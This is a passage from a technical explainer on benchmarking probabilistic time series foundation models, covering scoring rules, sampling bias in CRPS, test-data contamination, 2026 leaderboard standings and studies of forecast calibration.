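| 2 | 0.656 (+16%) | 0.712 (+15%) |

The decile score is therefore slightly more lenient than the exact CRPS, especially towards forecasts that are too narrow.

The score does not measure the predicted distribution beyond the lowest and highest deciles. For example, the spare part with rare orders of 1,000 units has the same nine deciles as the ordinary one. A forecast that omits these large orders therefore always gets the same score as one that includes them, even though planning with it can cost almost five times as much. Chronos-2 also predicts the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles, but none of the three benchmarks scores them.

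TIME's data preparation also removes some of the hardest cases. An automatic filter replaces values more than nine interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of the data) from the local median with the previous valid value. Many of these extreme values are probably sensor errors, but the filter would also remove a genuine crash or surge of that size. Another filter flags any series in which the five most common values make up at least half of the observations. It would flag the spare part, which takes only two values. A human reviewer could reinstate the series, but lumpy demand of this kind is likely to be rare in the benchmark.

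### Why few samples worsen the score

Models that generate samples have an additional disadvantage. The usual way to calculate the CRPS from m samples x₁, …, x_m is

(1/m) Σ |x_i − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |x_i − x_j|

The double sum runs over all m² pairs, including m pairs that match a sample with itself and have a distance of zero. These pairs make the average distance too small by a factor of 1 − 1/m. The formula therefore subtracts too little, and the expected score is too high by

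E|X − X′| / (2m)

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. For a perfect forecaster, the expected CRPS is half of E|X − X′|, so the sampled score is too high by a factor of 1 + 1/m. This is 5% with 20 samples and 1% with 100. If demand for a product is 80, 100 or 120 with equal probability, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 8.89, but 20 samples from it score 9.33 on average.

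The fair CRPS corrects this by dividing the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m², which excludes pairs of a sample with itself from the average. Its expected value equals the CRPS of the underlying distribution for any number of samples.

Without the correction, the score also rewards forecasts that are too narrow. If outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a model scored on 20 samples does best by drawing them from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.91. With 100 samples, the best standard deviation is 0.98. With one sample, it is 0, because the second term is zero and the score is just the distance between the sample and the outcome.

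GIFT-Eval and TIME estimate the nine deciles from the samples and then apply the pinball loss, rather than using this formula directly. Sampling errors in the deciles still have almost the same effect. For a correct normal forecast, they raise the score by roughly 5% with 20 samples and 1% with 100. The fair formula does not apply to deciles, so the simplest remedy is to draw more samples.

This may have influenced the first GIFT-Eval results. Aksu and colleagues ran Chronos with 20 samples, the setting in its official code. On energy data, Chronos-Large scored 0.659 relative to the seasonal naive forecast, and Moirai-Large led with 0.626. Dividing the Chronos score by 1.05 would give 0.628, almost closing the gap. But the full correction applies only if the forecasts are calibrated. In TIME, Qiao and colleagues drew 100 samples from Toto, Sundial and Moirai, and a 1% correction would not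 have changed any of their rankings.

### Can dividing by a baseline reward misreporting?

Dividing a proper score by another forecast's score can make it improper, because the divisor also depends on the outcome. Suppose demand is again 80, 100 or 120 with equal probability. The seasonal naive forecast repeats last year's demand of 90, so its error is 10, 10 or 30. If a benchmark calculated the ratio for this single week, an outcome of 120 would count a third as much as each of the others.

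A forecaster who knows the true distribution could exploit this by reporting probabilities of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. Her expected ratio would be 0.57, compared with 0.64 for the honest forecast. In general, the report with the best expected ratio divides each true probability by the baseline's error for that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It gives too little probability to outcomes that the baseline predicts badly.

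The benchmarks avoid most of this problem by adding up the errors from many forecasts before they divide. With 100 independent weeks, a single outcome barely changes the baseline's total error, so the incentive to misreport is negligible and the best report is about 33.5%, 33.5% and 33.1%.

The effect may be larger for tasks with little data. One task in TIME consists of two series of weekly unemployment claims, with four test windows of 13 weeks each. A single shock could raise the baseline's error across a whole window, so there are effectively few independent outcomes. Even so, to benefit, a developer would have to tune a model to the weaknesses of the seasonal naive forecast, and has little opportunity to do this with a general model across 100 tasks. The missing tails and the choice of tasks are more serious concerns in practice.

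### Test data in the training set

The three benchmarks consist largely of public data, and developers also train their models on large collections of public data. If a model was trained on the test values, its forecast partly reflects memorization.

Aksu and colleagues tested the effect by training new versions of Moirai on a collection without any GIFT-Eval test data. On the affected datasets, the original models usually did better than the new ones, and their advantage grew with the forecast horizon. Part of this advantage could come from other differences between the training collections, since removing datasets also leaves a model with less training data.

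A model can score poorly even when its training data overlaps with the test data. *Don't Learn the Shape* excludes the first TimesFM and Lag-Llama from its main comparison because their developers declared that they had trained them on test data. Both had a worse MASE than the seasonal naive forecast. According to the GIFT-Eval project's change log, *gift eval*, the leaderboard has shown such declarations in a separate column since August 2025 so that readers can filter the ranking.

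Shchur and colleagues apply a stricter definition. Developers must declare a task if they trained on any part of the same dataset at the same frequency, even if they left out the test period. The benchmark then replaces the model's score on that task with that of Chronos-Bolt. This gives developers of strong models a reason to avoid training on the benchmark's data, but a model weaker than Chronos-Bolt gets a better score from the substitution. Moirai 2 declared 28 of the 100 tasks, so more than a quarter of its result comes from Chronos-Bolt. The rule makes little difference for the other models. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai 2 and dropped the ten tasks that any other model had declared, the ranking stayed the same, and the skill score of TimesFM-2.5 rose from 42.2% to 43.0%.

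TIME uses data that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never included, such as parking availability in Singapore up to June 2025. This lowers the risk that a model was trained on the test data, but does not remove it. TIME's electricity prices, for example, come from a 2021 study whose data fev-bench also uses. Shchur and colleagues point out that developers can train future models on TIME's data too, so the benchmark will eventually depend, as others do, on developers honestly declaring what data they trained on.

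Keeping the test data secret, or collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist, would solve the problem. Shchur and colleagues argue that both are inconvenient for developing models, because developers cannot see where their model fails on secret data and may have to wait months for results on future data.

### Standings in autumn 2026

Google's TimesFM-3 was the strongest model in the comparisons of late summer. Google announced on 31 August that the model ranked first on three benchmarks. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported similar results from a comparison of 29 methods on fev-bench. TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto 2 finished ahead of the paper's own model, which came sixth. That is a strong result for TabPFN-3.5, a general model for tabular data with no additional training on time series. On 15 October, Mistral reported that Timestral led the pretrained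 zero-shot models.

The latest detailed figures for TIME are from May, when Khwaja and colleagues reported that versions of Toto 2 took the top three places on every measure. The largest version had the best probabilistic score, 0.532 relative to the seasonal naive forecast, and the 313-million-parameter version had the best MASE. These results come from the model's developer and predate TimesFM-3 and Timestral.

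Two separate groups have published full results for slightly older models. The table shows each model's percentage improvement over the seasonal naive forecast, as reported in the autumn 2026 revision of Shchur and colleagues' paper and in Qiao and colleagues' results from February.

| Model | fev-bench, probabilistic | fev-bench, MASE | TIME, probabilistic | TIME, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3 | 35.5 | 44.4 | 33.8 |
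| TiRex | 42.6 | 30.0 | 42.7 | 31.7 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2 | 30.2 | 43.3 | 33.1 |
| Toto 1 | 40.8 | 28.2 | 41.6 | 30.2 |
| Moirai 2 | 39.3 | 27.2 | 41.2 | 29.7 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 38.9 | 26.5 | 38.0 | 26.7 |
| Sundial | 33.4 | 24.7 | 33.7 | 24.2 |

The models rank in the same order in all four columns, except that TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 swap places in one. Amazon's Chronos-2 leads Amazon's benchmark, where it benefits from additional inputs, such as planned promotions, that most competitors ignore. On the 42 tasks with inputs that change over time, using them raised its probabilistic skill score from 40.9% to 47.0%. But Chronos-2 also came first in TIME, which provides no such inputs, so its lead over these models does not depend on the additional inputs.

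Probabilistic and point rankings also agree closely across all the models in each paper. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, is 0.97 for the 12 models in TIME and 0.94 for the win rates of the 21 models in fev-bench. The top eight models in fev-bench are in the same order in both rankings.

The two rankings differ more for the older methods. LightGBM falls from 11th place on MASE to 17th on the probabilistic score, while the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network trained separately for each task, rises from 13th to 9th. For leading foundation models, the probabilistic ranking therefore adds little to the point ranking. Their probabilistic scores mostly reflect how well they predict the center of the distribution, and models with similar scores could still differ substantially in how reliable their stated probabilities are.

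## What does it mean for a forecast to be calibrated, and how is it checked?

A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. Over many forecasts, about 10% of outcomes should exceed the predicted 0.9 quantile, and about 80% should fall between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. Calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, while sharpness, which is how concentrated the predicted distributions are, depends only on the forecasts. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue that forecasters should make their distributions as sharp as they can while keeping them calibrated.

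Calibration alone is too weak a goal. For example, the forecaster who predicted the same six demand values every week was perfectly calibrated but could not tell quiet weeks from busy ones.

Gneiting and colleagues show this in a simulation with 10,000 forecasts. For each forecast, they drew μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Here μ represents everything a forecaster could know in advance. An "ideal" forecaster knows μ and predicts the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always predicts the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. A third forecaster, based on an example by Hamill, knows μ but always predicts one of three wrong distributions, chosen at random: one centered half a unit too high, one centered half a unit too low, and one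 with a standard deviation 1.3 times the correct value.

| Forecaster | Coverage of the 90% interval | Average width | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

Coverage barely distinguishes the three, but the climatological intervals are 41% wider than the ideal ones. Stricter checks of calibration would not expose the climatological forecaster either. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, treat auto-calibration as the strictest form of calibration:

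P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y

A forecaster is calibrated if, whenever they predict a distribution F, the outcomes follow F. A climatological forecaster meets this condition by always predicting the long-run distribution of outcomes. Detecting how uninformative these forecasts are requires a measure of sharpness or a proper score such as the CRPS.

In practice, one forecasting method can have slightly worse coverage than another but be much sharper. Gneiting and colleagues compared methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest. The simplest method added recent forecast errors to the latest wind speed. Its 90% intervals covered 89.2% of outcomes and were 7.51 m/s wide on average. A method that also used data from nearby weather stations covered 88.4% with intervals averaging 5.31 m/s, and its CRPS was 19% lower.

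### Coverage and reliability diagrams

The basic check counts how many of N outcomes fall at or below the predicted τ quantile:

c(τ) = (1/N) Σ 1{yᵢ ≤ qᵢ(τ)}

For a calibrated model and a continuous outcome, c(τ) should be close to τ.

An interval can have the right coverage even when the forecast is biased. Suppose no outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile and 20% exceed the 0.9 quantile. The 80% interval then has 80% coverage, but a seller who stocks the 0.9 quantile of demand runs out twice as often as planned. Checking coverage at only one level can also mislead. In the wind comparison, a standard autoregressive model's 90% intervals covered 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals covered 55.6%.

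A reliability diagram shows all levels at once. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) describes the original form, used for forecasts of events such as rain, which groups forecasts with similar stated probabilities and plots how often the event occurred in each group. For quantile forecasts, the diagram plots the observed share c(τ) against the nominal level τ, and a calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. If the predicted distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes fall below the low quantiles and too few below the high ones, so the curve is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Distributions that are too wide give the opposite pattern. If the forecasts are too low, the whole curve lies below the diagonal.

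### The PIT histogram

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the value of the predicted cumulative distribution function at the outcome:

u = F(y)

The probability integral transform (PIT) value of an outcome, u, is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below that outcome. If the outcome equals the predicted 0.7 quantile, u is 0.7. For continuous distributions, u is at most τ exactly when the outcome is at or below the predicted τ quantile. With a calibrated model, this happens a fraction τ of the time, so the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and their histogram is flat. If a model predicts only the nine deciles, the analyst can count how many outcomes fall in each of the ten ranges they define, which should each contain 10% of the outcomes.

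The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong:

- A U shape usually means overconfidence, because too many outcomes fall in the tails of distributions that are too narrow.
- A hump in the middle means underconfidence, because the distributions are too wide.
- A slope means bias, with forecasts that are too low if the histogram rises to the right.

A U shape can also come from forecasts that have the correct width but are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are right. Hamill's forecaster is wrong every time, but his three kinds of error almost cancel, so the share of his PIT values below any level is within 0.32 percentage points of that level.

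### PCE, centered calibration error and interval width

Comparing many models requires a single number. The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) is the average vertical distance between the reliability curve and the diagonal:

PCE = average over τ of |c(τ) − τ|

*A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023) examined this kind of calibration on 57 tabular datasets. Adler and colleagues applied the PCE to time series foundation models, using the nine deciles. At these levels, the PCE ranges from 0 to 0.5, and a model scores 0.5 if every outcome falls below all its quantiles or above all of them. The PCE is in units of probability, so it is comparable across datasets, unlike the miscalibration part of the CRPS, which is in the units of the data.

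The PCE does not show the direction of the error. For this, Adler and colleagues define the centered calibration error (CCE), which compares the nominal coverage s of central intervals with their observed coverage:

CCE = average over s of (s − observed coverage)

They average over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. The value is positive when the intervals contain too few outcomes and negative when they contain too many. To measure sharpness, they also report the scaled interval width, which is the width of each predicted interval divided by the width of the same interval in the observed data. A climatological forecast has a scaled width of 1. The ideal forecaster in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues would have a scaled width of 0.71.

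The following table applies these measures to outcomes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Forecast | Outcomes in lowest / highest tenth of PIT | Coverage of 80% interval | PCE | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% / 10% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Half the correct standard deviation | 26% / 26% | 48% | 0.099 | 0.222 |
| Double the correct standard deviation | 0.5% / 0.5% | 99% | 0.110 | −0.248 |
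| Center too low by 0.5 | 4% / 22% | 75% | 0.151 | 0.044 |

The biased forecast's intervals have the correct width, but they are shifted and so miss more outcomes, which makes the CCE positive. Adler and colleagues therefore diagnose overconfidence only when the CCE is positive and the intervals are narrow. The CCE can also be zero for a miscalibrated model, because intervals that are too narrow at one level can offset intervals that are too wide at another.

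As a rough guide, Adler and colleagues consider a PCE below 0.05 much better than one above 0.15. But even with a PCE of 0.05, normal forecasts with the correct center can have standard deviations that are 27% too small and 80% intervals that contain only 65% of outcomes. The interval's coverage error is much larger than the PCE because it combines the errors at both ends.

### Stricter measures that stop errors from canceling

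Most forecasts cover several future steps, and computing one probabilistic calibration error (PCE) from all the steps pooled together can hide large errors. Suppose a model's 0.9 quantile covers 98% of outcomes at step 1 and 82% at step 2. Pooling the two steps gives a coverage of 90% and an error of zero, although neither step is calibrated. Averaging the absolute errors of the two steps instead gives (0.08 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.08.

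*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* turns this into a series of increasingly strict measures. Write c_h(τ) for the coverage at step h. The first two measures are

- pooled PCE = average over τ of |average over h of (c_h(τ) − τ)|
- per-step PCE = average over τ and h of |c_h(τ) − τ|

The third measure also separates forecasts by the value of the predicted quantile. Among all the occasions when the model predicts a 0.9 quantile of about 50 units, 90% of outcomes should be at or below 50, and the same should hold for every other predicted value. With C_h(τ) for the coverage given the predicted value,

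quantile-conditioned error = average over τ and h of E|C_h(τ) − τ|

To continue the example, suppose that half of the forecasts at each step have a low 0.9 quantile and half have a high one.

| | Coverage when the predicted quantile is low | Coverage when it is high | Overall coverage | Per-step error | Quantile-conditioned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 97% | 99% | 98% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
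| Step 2 | 70% | 94% | 82% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Both steps | | | 90% | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The pooled error is 0, the per-step error is 0.08 and the quantile-conditioned error is 0.10. Each is always at least as large as the one before, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Pooling lets errors at different steps cancel. The per-step PCE prevents this but still averages over forecasts with different predicted values, which the quantile-conditioned error separates. Separating forecasts increases the measured error only if errors of opposite sign were canceling. At step 1, coverage is too high for both low and high forecasts, so separating them doesn't change the error.

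A warehouse that orders the 0.9 quantile two weeks ahead expects to run short in 10% of weeks. In the example, it runs short in 30% of the weeks for which the model predicts a low quantile. Large errors can also cancel in real forecasts when results are pooled across time steps. For one model's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* reports a pooled PCE of 0.008 and a per-step PCE of 0.098, with coverage off by up to 38 percentage points at some hours.

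A stricter measure is the quantile-conditioned error at the worst step, which is 0.12 in the example. Auto-calibration is stricter than quantile-conditioned calibration because it conditions on the whole predicted distribution instead of one quantile at a time. It can rarely be checked directly, because predicted distributions almost never repeat exactly. All these measures treat future steps separately. As Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out, correct coverage at each step does not mean that a whole path stays inside the band. With 24 independent steps and 90% intervals, only about 8% of paths would stay inside at every step.

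### Grouping by outcome is misleading

Coverage can be much lower for extreme outcomes, such as price spikes, than it is overall. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) report that one standard model's 90% intervals covered 89.3% of British electricity prices overall, but only 6% of prices above £200 per megawatt-hour. However, they warn that judging forecasts only on extremes that occurred can reward uninformative forecasts.

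Even a perfect forecast fails this kind of check. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contain only about 60% of the highest 5% of outcomes, because these outcomes are extreme partly due to unpredictable chance. A forecaster who always predicted very high values would do better on these occasions but be useless on the rest. Quantile-conditioned calibration avoids the problem by grouping occasions according to the forecast, which is known in advance. Coverage of spikes can still be used to compare models tested on the same data, but 90% is not the right target.

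### Too few forecasts

Observed coverage fluctuates by chance. With N independent forecasts, the standard error of c(τ) for a calibrated model is

√(τ(1 − τ) / N)

For the 0.9 quantile, the share of outcomes that fall below the forecast has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points with 50 forecasts and 0.9 points with 1,000. Because the PCE takes absolute values, these fluctuations do not cancel out. At a single forecast step, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected PCE of about 0.05 with 50 forecasts and 0.01 with 1,000. A PCE of 0.05 could therefore reflect substantial miscalibration or none, depending on the number of forecasts.

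The problem is worse for the quantile-conditioned error, which divides the same data more finely. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* estimates this error with isotonic regression, which sorts the forecasts by predicted value and fits the non-decreasing coverage curve that best matches the data. This method doesn't require choosing bins, but it always fits some of the random noise. On datasets with fewer than 50 forecast windows, noise alone added an average of 0.043 to the difference between the quantile-conditioned error and the per-step PCE.

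To estimate this noise, the study randomly shuffles the records of hits and misses between series and leaves the predicted quantiles in place. This removes any link between coverage and predicted value without changing the PCE. The average difference over 999 shuffles estimates the part due to noise. The method needs at least two series.

Isotonic regression can also miss real errors, so a small estimated error does not prove that a forecast is calibrated. In the example, the method can detect the pattern at step 2 because coverage rises from 70% for low forecasts to 94% for high ones. If coverage fell from 94% to 70% instead, the fitted curve would be flat at 82%, and the estimated error would be 0.08 rather than 0.12.

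### Overlapping forecasts and dependent errors

The formula for the standard error assumes independent forecasts, but time series forecasts usually overlap. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand 24 hours ahead and issues a new forecast every hour. Two consecutive forecasts share 23 hours of unpredictable events, so if a sudden cold spell pushes demand above the predicted quantile in one forecast, demand will probably exceed it in the next as well. In the extreme case where hits and misses come in blocks of 24, 1,200 forecasts contain only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the standard error for the 0.9 quantile is 4.2 percentage points instead of 0.9.

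The number of forecasts in a study can be misleading. Adler and colleagues use every possible forecast window in their test data, which gives 1,800 heart-rate forecasts from only six series. The average coverage can still be accurate, but it is much less certain than it would be with 1,800 independent forecasts.

Standard calibration tests that ignore serial dependence produce p-values that are too low and so reject reliable forecasts too often, according to *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018). *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables* (Pinson, McSharry and Madsen, 2010) adapts the reliability diagram to account for serial correlation. Another option is to resample whole series instead of single forecasts, as *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* does to test whether coverage differs between steps.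 This preserves the dependence within each series but assumes that the series are independent of each other. A heat wave that affects all the power grids in a dataset would violate this assumption.

Dependence between PIT values over time can also be informative, but a histogram doesn't show it because it ignores their order. For ideal forecasts k steps ahead, PIT values k or more steps apart are independent. The autoregressive wind forecasts were made two hours ahead, but PIT values up to five hours apart were correlated. Gneiting and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model didn't adjust to rapid changes in the wind's variability.

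### Zeros and other repeated values

Coverage checks assume that no single value has a positive probability. This assumption fails for many series, such as sales of slow-moving products or solar power, which is zero every night. Demand for the warehouse's spare part, for example, is either 0 (probability 0.6) or 100 (probability 0.4). It is at or below the correct 0.1 quantile 60% of the time, and at or below the correct 0.7 quantile all the time. A perfect forecast therefore has a PCE of 0.23 and a CCE of −0.40, which would normally indicate severe underconfidence. For solar power at night, a perfect forecast of zero has the worst possible PCE, 0.5.

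Tiny changes in the forecast can also greatly affect coverage. If a model predicts −0.01 instead of 0 for the spare part's 0.1 quantile, coverage at that level drops from 60% to zero, although the difference doesn't matter for ordering stock.

The standard correction, which Gneiting and Resin include in their definition of the PIT, is to draw u at random from the range of the jump when the outcome is a value at which F jumps. For the spare part, u is drawn between 0 and 0.6 if demand is 0, and between 0.6 and 1 if demand is 100. The histogram of a perfect forecast is then flat again. But this requires the exact size of the jump, which a quantile model does not provide. If its quantiles are 0 up to level 0.6 and 100 from level 0.7, the jump at 0 could end anywhere between 0.6 and 0.7. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* instead flags datasets with many repeated values and checks whether its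 conclusions hold when those datasets are excluded.

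## Are current models calibrated on average?

The better models come close to their stated coverage on average across many datasets, but they can miss it by a wide margin on a single one. Adler and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ran what they call the first systematic study of calibration in time series foundation models. They tested five models that predict quantiles: Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2, TimesFM 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. They compared these with ARIMA and with N-BEATS, a neural network that they trained separately on each dataset.

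The six datasets contain hourly counts of online reviews, daily sales, glucose levels every five minutes, heart rates every second, daily crime reports in New York and monthly US patents. Each model forecast 64 steps ahead. The table shows the probabilistic calibration error (PCE), which is the gap between nominal and observed coverage averaged over the nine deciles.

| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
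|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.012 to 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Sales | 0.031 to 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Glucose | 0.031 to 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate | 0.048 to 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Crime | 0.014 to 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Patents | 0.154 to 0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

On every dataset except patents, the foundation models had a PCE near or below 0.05 and were better calibrated than both baselines. No foundation model was clearly the best. Seeing the sales data in training doesn't seem to have helped Moirai 2 and YingLong, which had the two highest errors of the five models on that dataset. Errors grew with the forecast step, but for reviews, sales and crime they were still close to 0.05 or below at step 64.

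Adler and colleagues also found no systematic over- or underconfidence among the foundation models as a group, except on the patents dataset. Individual models, however, tended to err in one direction. TiRex had slightly too many outcomes inside its intervals on all five of the other datasets, and YingLong had too few on four of them.

The patents data is different because the models probably got the level wrong. Adler and colleagues describe all models as overconfident there, since the intervals contained too few outcomes. But Moirai 2 had a PCE of 0.154 and a centered calibration error (CCE) of only 0.046. CCE is the average shortfall in interval coverage. Normal forecasts with the correct width and a center half a standard deviation too low give almost the same values, 0.151 and 0.044. A forecast that misjudges the trend over 64 months would produce this pattern. YingLong's CCE of 0.201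 suggests that its intervals were also much too narrow.

### Were the baselines fair?

ARIMA's poor calibration in this study is probably weak evidence about ARIMA itself. Adler and colleagues also tested every model on two artificial series, one of pure normal noise and one in which each value is 0.9 times the previous value plus noise. ARIMA can describe both processes exactly, so with more than 1,000 past values its intervals should be almost perfect. Its point forecasts were the most accurate of any model, but its intervals were about twice as wide as the spread of the data. Its PCE was 0.122 on both series, compared with 0.004 to 0.033 for the foundation models.

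Normal forecasts with double the correct standard deviation have a PCE of 0.110 and a CCE of −0.248, which is close to ARIMA's CCE of −0.244 on both series. The study therefore seems to have calculated ARIMA's intervals incorrectly, although it is unclear from the paper's description where an error might have occurred. *Foundation or Formula?* supports this suspicion, because its 80% intervals from the same software library's automatic ARIMA covered 79.4% of outcomes on average across 7,200 simulated series.

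The N-BEATS comparison is more informative, but the baseline is weak. Each training set had only about 700 time steps per series, and Adler and colleagues chose the network's settings by how well it scored on its own training data. The result is relevant to someone who has only a short series and is deciding whether to train a network or use a pretrained one. It doesn't establish that foundation models are better calibrated than a carefully tuned alternative.

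The doubts about ARIMA also affect the glucose example, in which ARIMA had the lowest weighted quantile loss despite being badly calibrated. Its loss was 56.26, just below TiRex's 56.56, but its PCE was 0.141 compared with 0.031 for TiRex, and its intervals were more than twice as wide.

This ranking is surprising because doubling the standard deviation of normally distributed forecasts with equally good medians raises the decile score by about 15%. ARIMA's median forecasts were also 2% less accurate than TiRex's by MASE, so ARIMA should have had a clearly worse loss. The two measures weight people and time periods differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The example is still weak evidence about how often choosing a model by its loss leads to a badly calibrated one.

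### Does the prediction head matter?

To isolate the effect of the prediction head, Adler and colleagues kept each pretrained network fixed and trained new heads on its internal representations. They trained all the heads on the same large, mixed collection of time series from the original Chronos project. One head, used as a control, predicted quantiles and matched the accuracy of the model's original head. The others predicted a normal distribution, a Student's t distribution, or a mixture of four distributions (normal, Student's t, log-normal and Laplace).

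The quantile, Student's t and mixture heads had very similar calibration errors on all the datasets. The normal head was consistently underconfident and usually had a higher probabilistic calibration error (PCE). Its point forecasts were about as good as the others', so the problem was mainly the shape of the distribution.

Adler and colleagues suggest that a normal distribution is not flexible enough. A simple example shows how this can lead to underconfidence. Suppose that forecast errors usually have a standard deviation of 1, but in 5% of cases, which the model cannot recognize in advance, the standard deviation is 5. The normal distribution with the highest likelihood must match the overall variance:

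0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 5² = 2.2

Its standard deviation is therefore 1.48, and its 80% interval contains 91% of outcomes. A few large errors widen the interval for every forecast. A Student's t distribution can account for these errors with heavier tails while staying narrow in the middle. A mixture of five normal distributions also worked well in the experiment, which fits this explanation because such a mixture can have heavy tails even though its components do not.

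The experiment shows that several kinds of head can extract a calibrated distribution from the same network. The choice of head may still matter during pretraining, because all five networks had already learned their representations with a quantile loss. A network trained with another loss from the start might represent uncertainty differently.

### Long forecasts

Feeding forecasts back into the context makes models overconfident. Adler and colleagues had the models forecast 256 steps on four datasets, excluding the heart rate and patent datasets because they were too short. They varied the output window from 16 to 128 steps and compared branching on quantiles with random draws from the predicted distributions.

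All the models that fed their forecasts back in as input were overconfident, but longer output windows and random draws each reduced the overconfidence. Branching with windows of 16 or 32 steps often produced a CCE above 0.15. For normal forecasts with the right center, a CCE of 0.15 corresponds to standard deviations about 35% too small and 80% intervals that contain only about 60% of outcomes. TiRex and YingLong, which forecast long horizons without feeding forecasts back, tended to be better calibrated and were not clearly over- or underconfident.

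A longer window puts a longer unrealistic sequence into the context, because its values are drawn independently at random. But it also reduces the number of times forecasts are fed back, since reaching 256 steps takes 15 rounds of feedback with a window of 16 and only one with a window of 128. Longer windows helped overall, which suggests that avoiding repeated feedback matters more, at least for windows of up to 128 steps.

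### Fourteen models on a broader set of data

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, from November 2026, covers more models and data than the earlier study, testing 14 models on the short-term tasks of 55 GIFT-Eval configurations, each a dataset at a particular frequency. It also includes models that output mixtures, bins or samples, which the earlier study did not. The table shows one size from each model family. The other five models are different sizes from the same families and had similar results.

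| Model | Output | Pooled PCE | Per-step PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.1 Large | Mixture | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Chronos-Bolt Base | Quantiles | 0.051 | 0.080 |
| Moirai-MoE Base | Mixture | 0.053 | 0.083 |
| TabPFN-TS | Bins | 0.063 | 0.087 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 0.064 | 0.092 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Quantiles | 0.074 | 0.101 |
| Chronos-T5 Base | Bins | 0.102 | 0.124 |
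| Sundial | Samples | 0.147 | 0.168 |

The differences among the first four models are too small to rank them, since each average has a standard error of 0.006 to 0.007. Chronos-T5 and Sundial are clearly worse. Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. A normal forecast with the right center would have the same coverage if its standard deviation were about 59% too small.

Drawing too few samples doesn't explain Sundial's result, since increasing the number from 100 to 500 lowered its pooled PCE only from 0.143 to 0.142 on the 42 configurations used for this check. The model may also take too few steps when it turns noise into a forecast, which could leave its samples too close together, but neither study tested this.

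The per-step PCE, which prevents errors at different forecast steps from canceling, was 40% higher than the pooled PCE on average. The increase was about 60% for TiRex but only 14% for Sundial, whose intervals are too narrow at most steps, so its errors cancel less when pooled. Some of the increase is noise, because each step has fewer outcomes than the pooled data. But the differences in coverage between steps were statistically significant in 82% of the model-dataset pairs that could be tested.

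Calibration was also worse at longer horizons. On the 21 configurations with short, medium and long tasks, the average pooled PCE across all models rose from 0.056 for short tasks (49 steps on average) to 0.085 for medium tasks (491 steps) and 0.097 for long tasks (737 steps). The per-step PCE rose from 0.073 to 0.144, so calibration was also more uneven from step to step in long forecasts.

### Do the two studies disagree?

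Adler and colleagues conclude that foundation models are well calibrated, while *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* finds widespread miscalibration. Their numbers are close, however, for the two models that both studies tested in the same version.

| Model | Average PCE in 2026 ICLR study, without patents | With patents | Pooled PCE on GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
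| Chronos-Bolt Base | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.051 |

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how the studies summarize similar results. Adler and colleagues treat patents as a difficult exception to otherwise good calibration. The later study averages over all configurations, so difficult datasets raise every model's average. Its results also vary widely across configurations. TiRex's standard error over the 55 configurations implies a standard deviation of about 0.05, as large as the average PCE. Since the PCE cannot be negative, this suggests that many configurations have below-average errors and a few have much larger ones.

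*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* has no classical or separately trained baselines, so even substantial calibration errors in its results would not contradict the claim that foundation models are better calibrated than such methods. Adler and colleagues also ran their comparison on a filtered part of GIFT-Eval and found the same advantage over N-BEATS and ARIMA, although the doubts about their ARIMA intervals apply there too.

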